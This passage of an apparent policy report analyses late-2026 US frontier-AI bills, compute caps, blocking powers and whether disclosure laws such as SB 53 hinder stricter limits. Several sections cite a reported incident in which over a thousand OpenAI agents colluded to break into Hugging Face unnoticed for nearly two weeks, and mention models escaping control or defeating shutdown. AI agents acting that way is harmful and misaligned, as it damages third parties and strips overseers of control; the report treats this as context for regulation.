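In the June directive, officials used blocking power against two models from one company. A rival's model with the same hacking ability could have stayed on sale. A capability red line would have named the forbidden ability beforehand and applied to every developer. A developer planning a new model in July could not have learned from Anthropic's case which ability to leave out. Both interventions concerned who could use a finished model and did not limit what a company could train.

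Open-weight models would be harder to stop. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. One difficulty is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A developer could argue that model weights are speech and that requiring a licence to publish them is censorship. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as unsettled but still recommends that Congress build free-speech protections into any licensing law.

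### How the Hugging Face break-in changed Congress

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 23 July, members of the House unveiled an "AI Kill Switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Supporters of such a power had previously relied mostly on forecasts and laboratory tests, but they could now cite a real attack by agents that a company had lost control of.

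Supporters of nearly every later bill cite the incident. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office stressed that more than 1,000 agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Schiff cited "rogue collusive AI agents" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). When three House members published their plan for the SAFE AI Act in November, Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

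The break-in does not account for all of the legislation. The first version of the FRONTIER Act came out on the same day as the kill-switch bill, but its sponsors had been circulating drafts for some time. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Scott Peters, a supporter who had backed an earlier draft so that it could be improved.

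Also in July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office presents another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as a direct response to the statement. The bill would have the government track how well AI systems can develop their successors, but would not limit those systems.

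In July, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors promised uniform national rules to replace a patchwork of state ones. By December, the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the other two recent proposals.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced forthcoming legislation that is the strictest of the four proposals. According to their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. It would also halt all "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

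The permanent ban is a capability red line, because a developer could not satisfy it by adding safeguards. The temporary halt is a moratorium whose length depends on the agency. A president could prolong it by leaving agency posts unfilled or end it early by approving minimal rules.

The new agency, advised by a board of experts, would monitor frontier systems at every stage. It would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as defeating a shutdown command or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. These provisions begin to address what happens to a model once a test shows that it has crossed a red line, which the international calls left open.

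A company that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. An individual could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. SB 53 imposes only fines.

Sanders's office says the bill would hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their past promises to halt development. Those promises were conditional, so the bill's unconditional ban on superintelligence would go much further.

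### Would the ban cover today's models?

The summary defines a system as superintelligence if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a "broad range of domains or tasks", or if somebody could easily modify it to reach that level. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

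Under the bill, a system only has to match people on a broad range of tasks to count as "superintelligence", which is closer to what researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most people use "superintelligence" for something far beyond human ability. MIRI's definition, for example, requires a system to be substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

Suppose an agency tested a model on 100 varied mental tasks and found that it matched people on 70 and fell short on 30. MIRI's definition would not cover it. The bill's probably would, since 70 kinds of task sound like a broad range. The agency would also have to decide which people the model must match:

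| Whom the model must match | On how many tasks | Would the leading models of late 2026 qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | A broad range | Yes, and so would many older models |
| A specialist in each field | A broad range | Very probably |
| A specialist in each field | Every task | Probably not, but the summary does not say "every" |

The leading models write software, prove new mathematical theorems and answer specialist questions across many sciences. A developer could certainly find tasks that people still do better, but under the summary's wording that would be a weak defence.

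Read literally, the first definition would permanently outlaw products that many people already use. The clause on easy modification makes it even broader, because anyone with a model's weights can train it further or connect it to new tools.

The sponsors probably don't intend the definition of superintelligence to cover current models. If it did, there would be little reason for a separate, temporary pause on advanced AI, since the permanent ban would already forbid anything better. Sanders's office also describes the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence", which is a higher standard than matching it. A judge might use this evidence to read the definition narrowly, but a company whose staff faced 20 years in prison would not want to rely on that.

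Drafters could set a higher threshold by requiring a system to exceed leading experts at nearly all cognitive work. The ban would then not cover today's products, but an agency might be unable to show that a system met the test until somebody had built one. The second definition has a similar problem, because nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. "Undermining" a government might also include much less than a coup, such as running an effective disinformation campaign.

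### Three bills built on blocking power

The other three proposals would leave most decisions to officials. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
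| What it would forbid | All superintelligence, and advanced AI development until rules exist | Releasing an advanced model without approval | Deploying a model that does not meet government safety standards | Releasing a model that the government has blocked |
| Who decides | Congress sets the ban, and a new agency applies it | A regulator, relying on independent verifiers | Commerce officials, with government evaluators inside companies | A regulator, relying on independent verifiers |
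| What triggers action | A system's capabilities, or any advanced development during the pause | A developer's plan to release a model | Tests before internal or outside use, or an emergency | A finding that a model is dangerous |
| Main type of limit | Red line and moratorium | Blocking power, through licences | Government-set standard and blocking power | Blocking power |
| Sponsors | Sanders (independent) and Casar (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representatives Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
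| Status in early December 2026 | Announced 3 September | Announced 3 December | Discussion draft of 2 December | Revised bill published |

Targeted News Service, which republishes official press releases, dates the SAFE text to 2 December and Schiff's announcement to 3 December. None of the four bills was law by early December. Unfinished bills lapse when Congress's two-year term ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the new Congress.

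MONITOR would require approval for every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. The main difference from June would be that companies would know they needed permission.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. It grew out of H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) sponsored in July with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

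*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes that first version as a visibility bill backed by a strong emergency authority. The bill would have required transparency and incident reports from any developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have had to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit and register. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

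SAFE is the only one of the four bills with a Republican sponsor, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three regulatory ones. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Violations would carry civil penalties. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, a rule that seems written with Hugging Face in mind.

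The three bills would differ in how they treat the model discussed above, whose tests show that it can give serious help with a biological weapon. Under MONITOR, the developer could not release the model without approval but could apparently let its own researchers use it. Under SAFE, evaluators would see the model before those researchers used it. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, the government could block the model as dangerous, although no federal standard would define in advance what counts as dangerous. All three bills would allow a release if officials found the safeguards good enough.

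Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, the estimate MIRI uses, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fivefold over those 18 months. Hashim and colleagues' comparison gives no penalties or starting dates for MONITOR or the revised FRONTIER Act.

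### A limit on the pace of development

The SAFE draft also contains the provision closest to a compute cap. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department that tests frontier models, require a company to set and obey limits "on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs to the development" of its frontier models.

Inputs presumably include training compute, and could include chips or data. Suppose CAISI let a company at most double the compute of its largest training run each year, starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The company could use 10^27 FLOP after one year, 2 × 10^27 after two and 4 × 10^27 after three. MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped all three runs.

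A bound on compute would not by itself double the company's capabilities at most, because algorithms improve too. A useful measure is effective compute, the amount a company would have needed to get the same result with the algorithms it had at the start. Its yearly growth is

growth in compute × growth in efficiency = 2 × 3 = 6

if efficiency triples each year. To hold effective compute to a doubling, CAISI would have to make actual compute shrink by a third each year, since 2/3 × 3 = 2. After three years the largest permitted run would be about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

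The option of bounding capabilities matters because such a bound would count gains from any source, but CAISI would run into the measurement problems described earlier. An official would probably want to bound both compute and capabilities, so that a company could not evade the limits by exploiting a weakness in one.

The provision still falls short of a compute cap because Congress would not set a number, CAISI would not have to use the power, and the bounds could change or apply only to capabilities. In the wording that Hashim and colleagues quote, the company would "specify" the bounds. If that means the company proposes the figure and CAISI only enforces it, the company would be setting its own limit, backed by government enforcement. CAISI would have much more power if it could reject the figure and demand a lower one. Under Jakub Pachocki's proposal for common limits, companies would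 make a similar promise voluntarily.

CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. That would bring American law close to the Beijing scientists' red line on self-improvement. But the SAFE version would restrict how a company works rather than what its model can do, so a company could still own a model capable of doing the research alone.

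### The case against these powers

Opponents say the government does not need a new law to test models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI models to test before release since 2024, and that other leading labs have since agreed to do the same. Labs could share any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, and officials could respond through existing channels. This would probably work if the company cooperates and testers notice the danger in time, but it would not stop a company from releasing a model despite a warning.

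The institute's larger objection is that a choke point built with good intentions will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The Center for American Progress shares this fear but sees it as a reason for Congress to legislate. It warns that an administration could give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election, or hold back one company's release while allowing that of a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It asks for mandatory disclosure of any restriction, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

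June's events weaken the institute's argument but don't refute it. An administration used such a choke point without any new law, but the export-control theory is legally shaky. That restrains the government, because a company willing to sue might win. Clear authority from Congress would remove this restraint, so a statute would have to replace it with others, such as published standards, quick decisions and a duty on the government to justify each refusal in court.

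Competition with China is the other main objection. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warned in June that limits on release and export threatened to slow American innovation and let Chinese companies win foreign customers. The delay to GPT-5.6's wide release lasted only 12 days, so it probably did little harm. A limit on how fast training compute can grow could do much more. If American companies could only double their training compute each year, a Chinese rival that started with the same amount and quadrupled it each year would have eight times as much after three years. Pacing the Frontier asked for an international effort, which no bill in Congress can create by itself.

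Some companies would accept a narrow blocking power. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the bill would let the government block a launch if the model posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These figures closely follow SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but the draft would let officials stop a model instead of only requiring the company to write about the danger.

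*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. The second claim is plausible if courts treated the draft's conditions as the only grounds for government action, since the administration now acts without having to meet any. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

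## Does a disclosure law make hard limits harder to pass later?

The objection to Anthropic's draft was that a weak law could leave a dangerous model harder to stop than no law at all. This is one version of the lock-in argument, whose supporters fear that a disclosure law will use up the political chance for a stricter one or obstruct it. Others see disclosure as a step toward stricter laws, because a government needs information and trained staff before it can write a workable limit. The fourteen months since Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 offer a first, rough test of both views.

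### Five ways an early law could block a later one

The most direct way a disclosure law could make hard limits harder to pass is through federal preemption, where Congress overrides stricter state laws. A state that later wanted to ban dangerous releases would have to persuade Congress first. If disclosure laws do impede hard limits this way, we would expect federal bills that borrow the states' disclosure rules to also override stricter state laws.

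States can copy each other's disclosure laws without any federal action. State legislators have small staffs, so they tend to start from a text that another state has already negotiated with the industry. Each copy makes the original look more normal, and companies can oppose anything stricter as a departure from it. One would expect states to pass nearly identical laws, and to weaken stricter bills to be closer to the first law before passing them.

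A disclosure law may also give companies and regulators a reason to resist a different set of rules, because companies will already have hired compliance lawyers and states will have set up reporting channels. If so, companies that fought the law would start defending it whenever someone proposes stricter rules.

Another mechanism is psychological. Once a disclosure law passes, legislators can say they have dealt with AI, and voters who believe them may stop asking for more. If this mechanism is real, we would expect public demand for regulation to fall after the law passes, or legislators to reject new bills, arguing that the existing law needs time to work.

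Lock-in could also happen through the courts. In a negligence case, the court asks how much care a reasonable company would have taken (the "standard of care"), and common industry practice is evidence of that. If every developer publishes similar self-set limits, those limits could become the standard, and a developer that stayed within them would have a strong defence. Judges and legislators would probably then begin to treat a developer that follows its own framework as careful enough.

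### Disclosure as a stepping stone

A legislator who wants to ban models above some level of danger needs a definition of the danger, people who can test for it, and a record of what has gone wrong. A disclosure law can supply these without anyone having to decide where that level is. It also puts companies' promises on record, so if a company breaks one, campaigners can cite it as evidence that self-set limits don't work. If this view is right, later bills would reuse the first law's definitions for stricter purposes, regulators would gain staff and skill, and legislators would cite the reports that companies have filed.

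*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) makes the argument about staff in detail. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. Heavy regulation might then be necessary, and only the federal government could realistically carry it out. Because an agency can't acquire the expertise in a few months, Bullock argues that Congress should start building it now, and that running a disclosure and audit scheme is a way to begin. Even if officials ran the scheme badly at first, the legal powers would already exist once there was the political will to use them.

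The same article also contains a lock-in argument. The two arguments are consistent because the benefit and the danger come from different parts of a bill. A disclosure duty can train regulators while a preemption clause in the same bill stops the states from going further.

### The attempts to override state law

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the bill Bullock was discussing, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that sponsors circulate such drafts to collect comments before they formally introduce a bill. The July version of the FRONTIER Act developed from this draft.

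According to Bullock, parts of the draft's transparency section repeat SB 53 almost word for word. In return for national rules, the draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expected the clause to affect the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois most. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

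The draft's definition of development includes training a model and deciding, before deployment, whether it meets the applicable safety or capability thresholds. That covers most of the places where a state could set a hard limit:

| State measure | Probable effect of the June draft |
|---|---|
| The existing disclosure laws | Overridden for three years |
| A cap on training compute | Overridden, since training counts as development |
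| A ban on building a model with a named ability | Overridden for the same reason |
| A ban on releasing a dangerous model | Open to dispute, because the draft spares rules on distribution but counts the developer's decision before release as development |
| General consumer law, such as California's Unfair Competition Law | Unaffected, because it does not single out AI |

A state could not easily escape the clause by rewording a limit. Bullock expects courts to consider what a law does as well as what it says, as the Supreme Court did when it struck down a California rule on the sale of certain pork. The justices treated that rule as regulating slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, a state ban on selling models trained with more than a set amount of compute would probably count as a ban on training them.

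A three-year pause would be short in most areas of law, but MIRI assumes algorithmic progress fast enough to cut the compute needed for a given ability 27-fold in that time. Bullock worries mainly that the pause would block the stricter laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the risks become harder to deny. States have passed AI safety laws much more easily than Congress has, so a federal framework written for the models of 2026 might stay in place long after it became inadequate.

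Congress was already considering a ten-year halt to state AI laws before SB 53 existed, so disclosure laws did not create the push for preemption. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the halt from a budget bill. But disclosure laws may have helped preemption win support later. The 2025 proposal offered almost nothing in place of the state laws. According to Bullock, Obernolte then spent months looking for a Democrat to support a new version. The 2026 draft offered safety rules that three state legislatures had already passed, and Trahan agreed to sponsor it. This fits the lock-in argument well, although Trahan gave a different reason, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model.

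The July FRONTIER Act kept the aim of uniform national rules, but by September Senate negotiators were considering a different bargain. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on a draft that would override state AI laws but also create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government would have.

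That draft complicates the lock-in argument because it would have stopped states from going further while setting a stronger limit than any state has enacted. Whether it would have helped or hurt the cause of hard limits depends on how often officials would have used the blocking power, which cannot be known from the draft.

Hashim and colleagues call the lack of preemption in the three December bills a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. But preemption could easily return if a compromise emerges in 2027, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and preemption is the concession that Republicans such as Obernolte and Cruz have wanted.

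Voters seem to dislike overriding state law. *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, reports what it calls overwhelming opposition from both parties in three surveys between June and November 2025. The institute campaigns on the issue, and most people have probably never thought about preemption, so their answers may depend heavily on how the pollster described it. The 99–1 vote is better evidence that preemption is politically risky.

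### How closely later texts follow California's

New York is the clearest example of copying, because its legislature replaced a ban on dangerous releases with rules modelled on California's SB 53. Without that law, Governor Hochul could not have asked for this substitution.

Still, without California's law, Hochul might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047 when no state had a disclosure law to offer as an alternative. New York could then have had neither a ban nor a disclosure law. Or she might have negotiated a milder ban with a clearer definition of unreasonable risk. California's law kept New York from getting a hard limit only if she would have negotiated that milder ban, and nobody can know whether she would have.

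The federal texts also follow California closely. Under the July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer would, as in SB 53, choose its own risk thresholds, comply with its own framework and justify any material change to it within 30 days.

Some of the bill's additions could make a later limit harder to pass. Commerce Department officials could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, even as algorithms improved. The bill would also treat a model's catastrophic risk as acceptable if the expected benefits outweighed it. An auditor could therefore approve a model with a dangerous ability because it was also very useful, whereas a capability red line would prohibit the model regardless of its usefulness. If regulators and auditors spent years weighing benefits against risks, they might come to see an absolute prohibition as unreasonable.

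But legislators have also strengthened the text as they copied it. Illinois added annual audits. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June draft made incidents reportable even without actual harm and allowed federal and state attorneys general to seek court orders. The July bill listed any loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, which SB 53 did not cover.

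The June draft would also have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock cites xAI to show why this matters. The company complies with SB 53 by publishing a minimal framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

So the basic design has survived while its enforcement has become stricter, and each side can cite this as support. A better test is whether a text that began as a disclosure law ever becomes a limit. The revised FRONTIER Act would meet that test if Congress enacted it, because it includes a power to block models. Its sponsors built it on the July bill, which came from the June draft, which borrowed from SB 53.

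### What companies and regulators have built

So far there is little sign that companies are defending disclosure laws to protect what they have spent on compliance. They have not spent much, because SB 53 imposes few duties and the leading developers were already writing frameworks. OpenAI opposed the law in 2025 and in August 2026 asked California to toughen it, the opposite of what this mechanism predicts. Anthropic, which had supported the law, later drafted a federal bill that would do more than SB 53.

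That draft is good evidence for the stepping-stone argument because it uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk to determine when the government can use a blocking power. The same definition can also limit the government's power, as the draft's critics complained.

The state laws have done less to build expertise. SB 315 gives Illinois officials no explicit power to write detailed rules for the audits it requires, and the AI companies will choose and pay their auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble, until audits mean little. New York's financial regulator will have some power to write rules, and money from developers to pay for its work, but not until 2027. The federal testing office, CAISI, has been gaining experience since 2024, but through voluntary agreements with companies rather than a disclosure law.

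Incident records have also been a disappointment. SB 53 did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face break-in, the event members of Congress cite most. If California's complaint is right about how many losses of control OpenAI did not disclose, the most useful evidence for a limit came from an investigation by officials who could demand answers. A stronger disclosure law might have produced the same figures sooner, so this is an argument against SB 53's narrow definitions more than against disclosure.

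Published commitments have been more useful. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its commitments in February and September 2026 because SB 53 required the company to publish them and made it unlawful to break them. Neither accusation has yet led to a penalty under the act.

On the standard of care, New York's legislature came close to doing what the lock-in argument predicts. It described frameworks that companies had already adopted and based the law on them. Courts are freer to decide that an industry's usual practice is not careful enough. In 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for failing to carry working radios, although few tug companies supplied them at the time. A court could likewise decide that the whole AI industry was careless. California's suit against OpenAI may help show whether judges are inclined to do so, because it accuses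 the company both of breaking its own policies and of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. If the second accusation succeeded by itself, following one's own framework would not be a complete defence.

### Do lawmakers and voters think the matter is settled?

Many campaigners want more than disclosure. On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders and members of the US Senate, in a letter signed and published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, set by the government rather than the companies. They also wanted compulsory independent evaluation of models before internal or external use, and a federal law that left states free to do more.

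The letter contains no compute cap, red line or moratorium. Its signatories called their demands a minimum, and one signatory was Malo Bourgon of MIRI, which proposed the 10^24 FLOP ceiling. The letter is therefore evidence that people still want more than disclosure, but not that a broad coalition supports a hard limit.

Most of the signatories already wanted stricter rules, so a disclosure law was unlikely to satisfy them. Alex Bores is a more informative case, because he sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, saw it lose its ban on dangerous releases, and then signed a letter asking Congress for binding standards. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who backed the July FRONTIER Act, called that bill "only the first step" in the sponsors' announcement, Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Sponsors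 often say this about compromises, and it doesn't commit them to anything. California's government provides better evidence, because it has the oldest of the three laws and still recommended an emergency shutdown power in November.

Several Democrats who might run for president in 2028 avoided supporting Senator Sanders's push for a pause on AI, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Candidates in the 2026 elections were more willing to back pauses on data centres. For example, Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium. A state that stops new data centres restricts where companies can add computing power, but it does not limit any training run, and a company can build elsewhere.

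Polls are a more direct test of whether disclosure laws calm the public. The earliest useful one dates from January 2025, before any state had a frontier AI law, and appears in a collection of surveys by Public Citizen, a consumer group that also signed the September letter. Three polls from September 2026 were about the pace of AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) and *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News) reported two of them, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) described the third, by the AP-NORC research centre. In October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covered a poll about superintelligence.

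| Date | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Americans | Requiring safety measures, and approval by a government board before deployment | 73% in favour | Public Citizen |
| Published 16 September 2026 | Voters | Whether AI is moving too fast | Half said it is | Gold |
| Published 18 September 2026 | Americans | The future pace of AI development | They want to slow it but not stop it | CBS News |
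| 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly | Labow |
| Published 30 October 2026 | Voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | More than half opposed | Mousicos |

These results don't suggest that the public considers the matter closed. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports that in early October, most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll also wanted new regulations and said that the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough. In December, Hashim and colleagues mentioned a poll for their own publication in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

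Support for any particular limit is harder to measure. A person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a law to slow it. Someone who opposes companies building superintelligence might accept a government project, or might prefer strict licensing to a ban. The January 2025 question combined safety measures with government approval, so a respondent who wanted only the safety measures may have said yes to both. The CBS result suggests a temporary or partial limit would be much more popular than the permanent ban in Sanders's bill.

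An international cap would also face divided public opinion. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 49% preferred to act alone. Six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. The poll was taken before the summer's incidents, which may have changed some minds.

The polls can't show a trend either, because the pollsters asked different questions of different groups. Even two September polls that asked nearly the same question differed by about 14 points in the share answering "too fast", and one surveyed voters while the other surveyed all adults. SB 53 would have to shift public opinion a lot for the effect to stand out against differences of that size.

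### Other causes and the missing comparison

Public concern was already growing before the laws could have had much effect. In December 2025, three months after Newsom signed SB 53 and shortly before it took effect, a Fox News poll found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Most people outside California, and probably many in it, have never heard of the law. Voters can't be reassured by a law they don't know exists, so any reassuring effect would have to be mainly on legislators.

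The incidents of July 2026 then changed opinion while the disclosure laws were still new, so existing polls can't separate the effect of the laws from that of the incidents. If the laws had reduced support for a hard limit by 5 percentage points and the incidents had raised it by 15, polls would have shown a 10-point rise, and disclosure would have appeared to do no harm. Polls would have shown the same rise if the laws and the incidents had each added 5 points.

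Leaders of frontier AI companies were also calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which may help explain why the December bills leave state law in place.

The laws are also too new to show their long-term effects. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. Preemption could happen in a single vote, but compliance departments and legal standards of care take years to form, so a disclosure law that looks harmless after one year could still be an obstacle to hard limits a decade after it takes effect.

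The effect of disclosure laws is hard to isolate because no country much like the United States, with frontier developers and the same incidents, lacks a disclosure law. The nearest substitute is the federal government, since Congress has passed no disclosure law for frontier AI. The federal government and California both moved towards blocking powers in the second half of 2026, though only California already had a disclosure law. This counts slightly against lock-in, but the two moves were not independent, because members of Congress had access to California's text and were reacting to the same events.

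Comparing states would not isolate the effect of a disclosure law either. California, New York and Illinois passed such laws partly because their legislators already cared about AI risk, and those legislators would be more likely than others to seek stricter rules later, regardless of the first law's effect. Researchers could avoid this problem when studying public opinion by telling a random half of respondents about SB 53 and then asking everyone whether they support a hard limit, as others have done with mild and strict climate policies.

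## What happened in other fields where disclosure came first?

The AI laws are too new to show whether a weak rule holds back a stronger one, but other fields offer evidence from experiments and regulatory histories. Experiments can compare people who have just seen a mild measure with people who haven't, but these experiments measure opinions only over a few minutes. Regulatory histories cover decades of real law, though nobody assigned the laws at random.

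### Can modest self-regulation reduce demand for a law?

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether companies can prevent strict rules by adopting mild ones themselves. The researchers ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, all groups that ask for environmental regulation.

In Malhotra (2019), participants first rated their support for strict measures, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about a voluntary industry programme and rated the strict measures again. In some versions companies promised packaging with 30% recycled content, a shallow commitment, and in others they promised 70%. The versions also varied in whether half or all of the companies in the industry took part.

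Modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation. In the researchers' simulations, the side favouring regulation dominated in 68% of cases when companies did nothing. That fell to 4% when every company made the deep commitment, and to 16% when every company made the shallow one. The shallow commitment therefore gave the industry about four-fifths of the political benefit of the deep one. Programmes that only half the companies joined apparently made little difference.

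Frontier safety frameworks are broad and shallow, roughly like the voluntary programmes that worked best for companies. Most leading developers have one, and each decides how much to promise. A disclosure law extends them to every large developer without making the promises more demanding. But participants in these experiments were reacting to voluntary programmes, and they might see a law differently, either as a more convincing substitute for strict rules or as a sign that the government has started to act.

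### Can a mild policy reduce support for a strict one?

A second set of experiments, published by American behavioural scientists in 2019, is closer to the case of two competing laws. The strict policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The mild one was a "nudge", a policy that steers people without forcing them, which would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

Some participants could adopt only the tax or nothing. Others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so they didn't have to give up the tax to get the nudge. In later experiments everyone considered both policies, but the order varied between participants. A retirement version used automatic enrolment in a savings plan as the nudge and an expansion of Social Security, the state pension, as the strict policy.

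| Participants | Strict policy | Support without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| 401 online | Carbon tax | 72% | 63% | No |
| 399 online | Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | 46% | 38% | No |
| 402 online | Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| 409 online | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% | Yes |
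| 401 online | Larger Social Security | 59% | 41% | Yes |
| 321 policy-school graduates | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| 320 policy-school graduates | Larger Social Security | 64% | 54% | No |
| 379 online | Carbon tax | 70% | 60% | No |

All nine comparisons show a drop, ranging from about 8 to 19 percentage points, although four are not statistically significant on their own. The graduates, who also showed a drop, matter most for lawmaking because more than half said they had held a job that influenced public policy.

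When the researchers paired the carbon tax with the retirement nudge, support for the tax stayed at 44%. A nudge reduced support only when it addressed the same problem as the tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Considering the tax first did not make people like the nudge less.

The researchers then found two ways to remove the effect. Telling people that the nudge would cut emissions only slightly brought support for the tax back to 72%. Telling them that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes brought it to 73%. Support for the nudge stayed close to 80% both times. A legislator who wants a disclosure law now and a limit later could plausibly copy the first method, by saying openly that disclosure will not stop a dangerous model.

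People made these hypothetical choices minutes after reading a short description. Voters rarely see two policies side by side, and a politician who has passed a mild law may have learned something from putting it into practice.

### Later studies disagree

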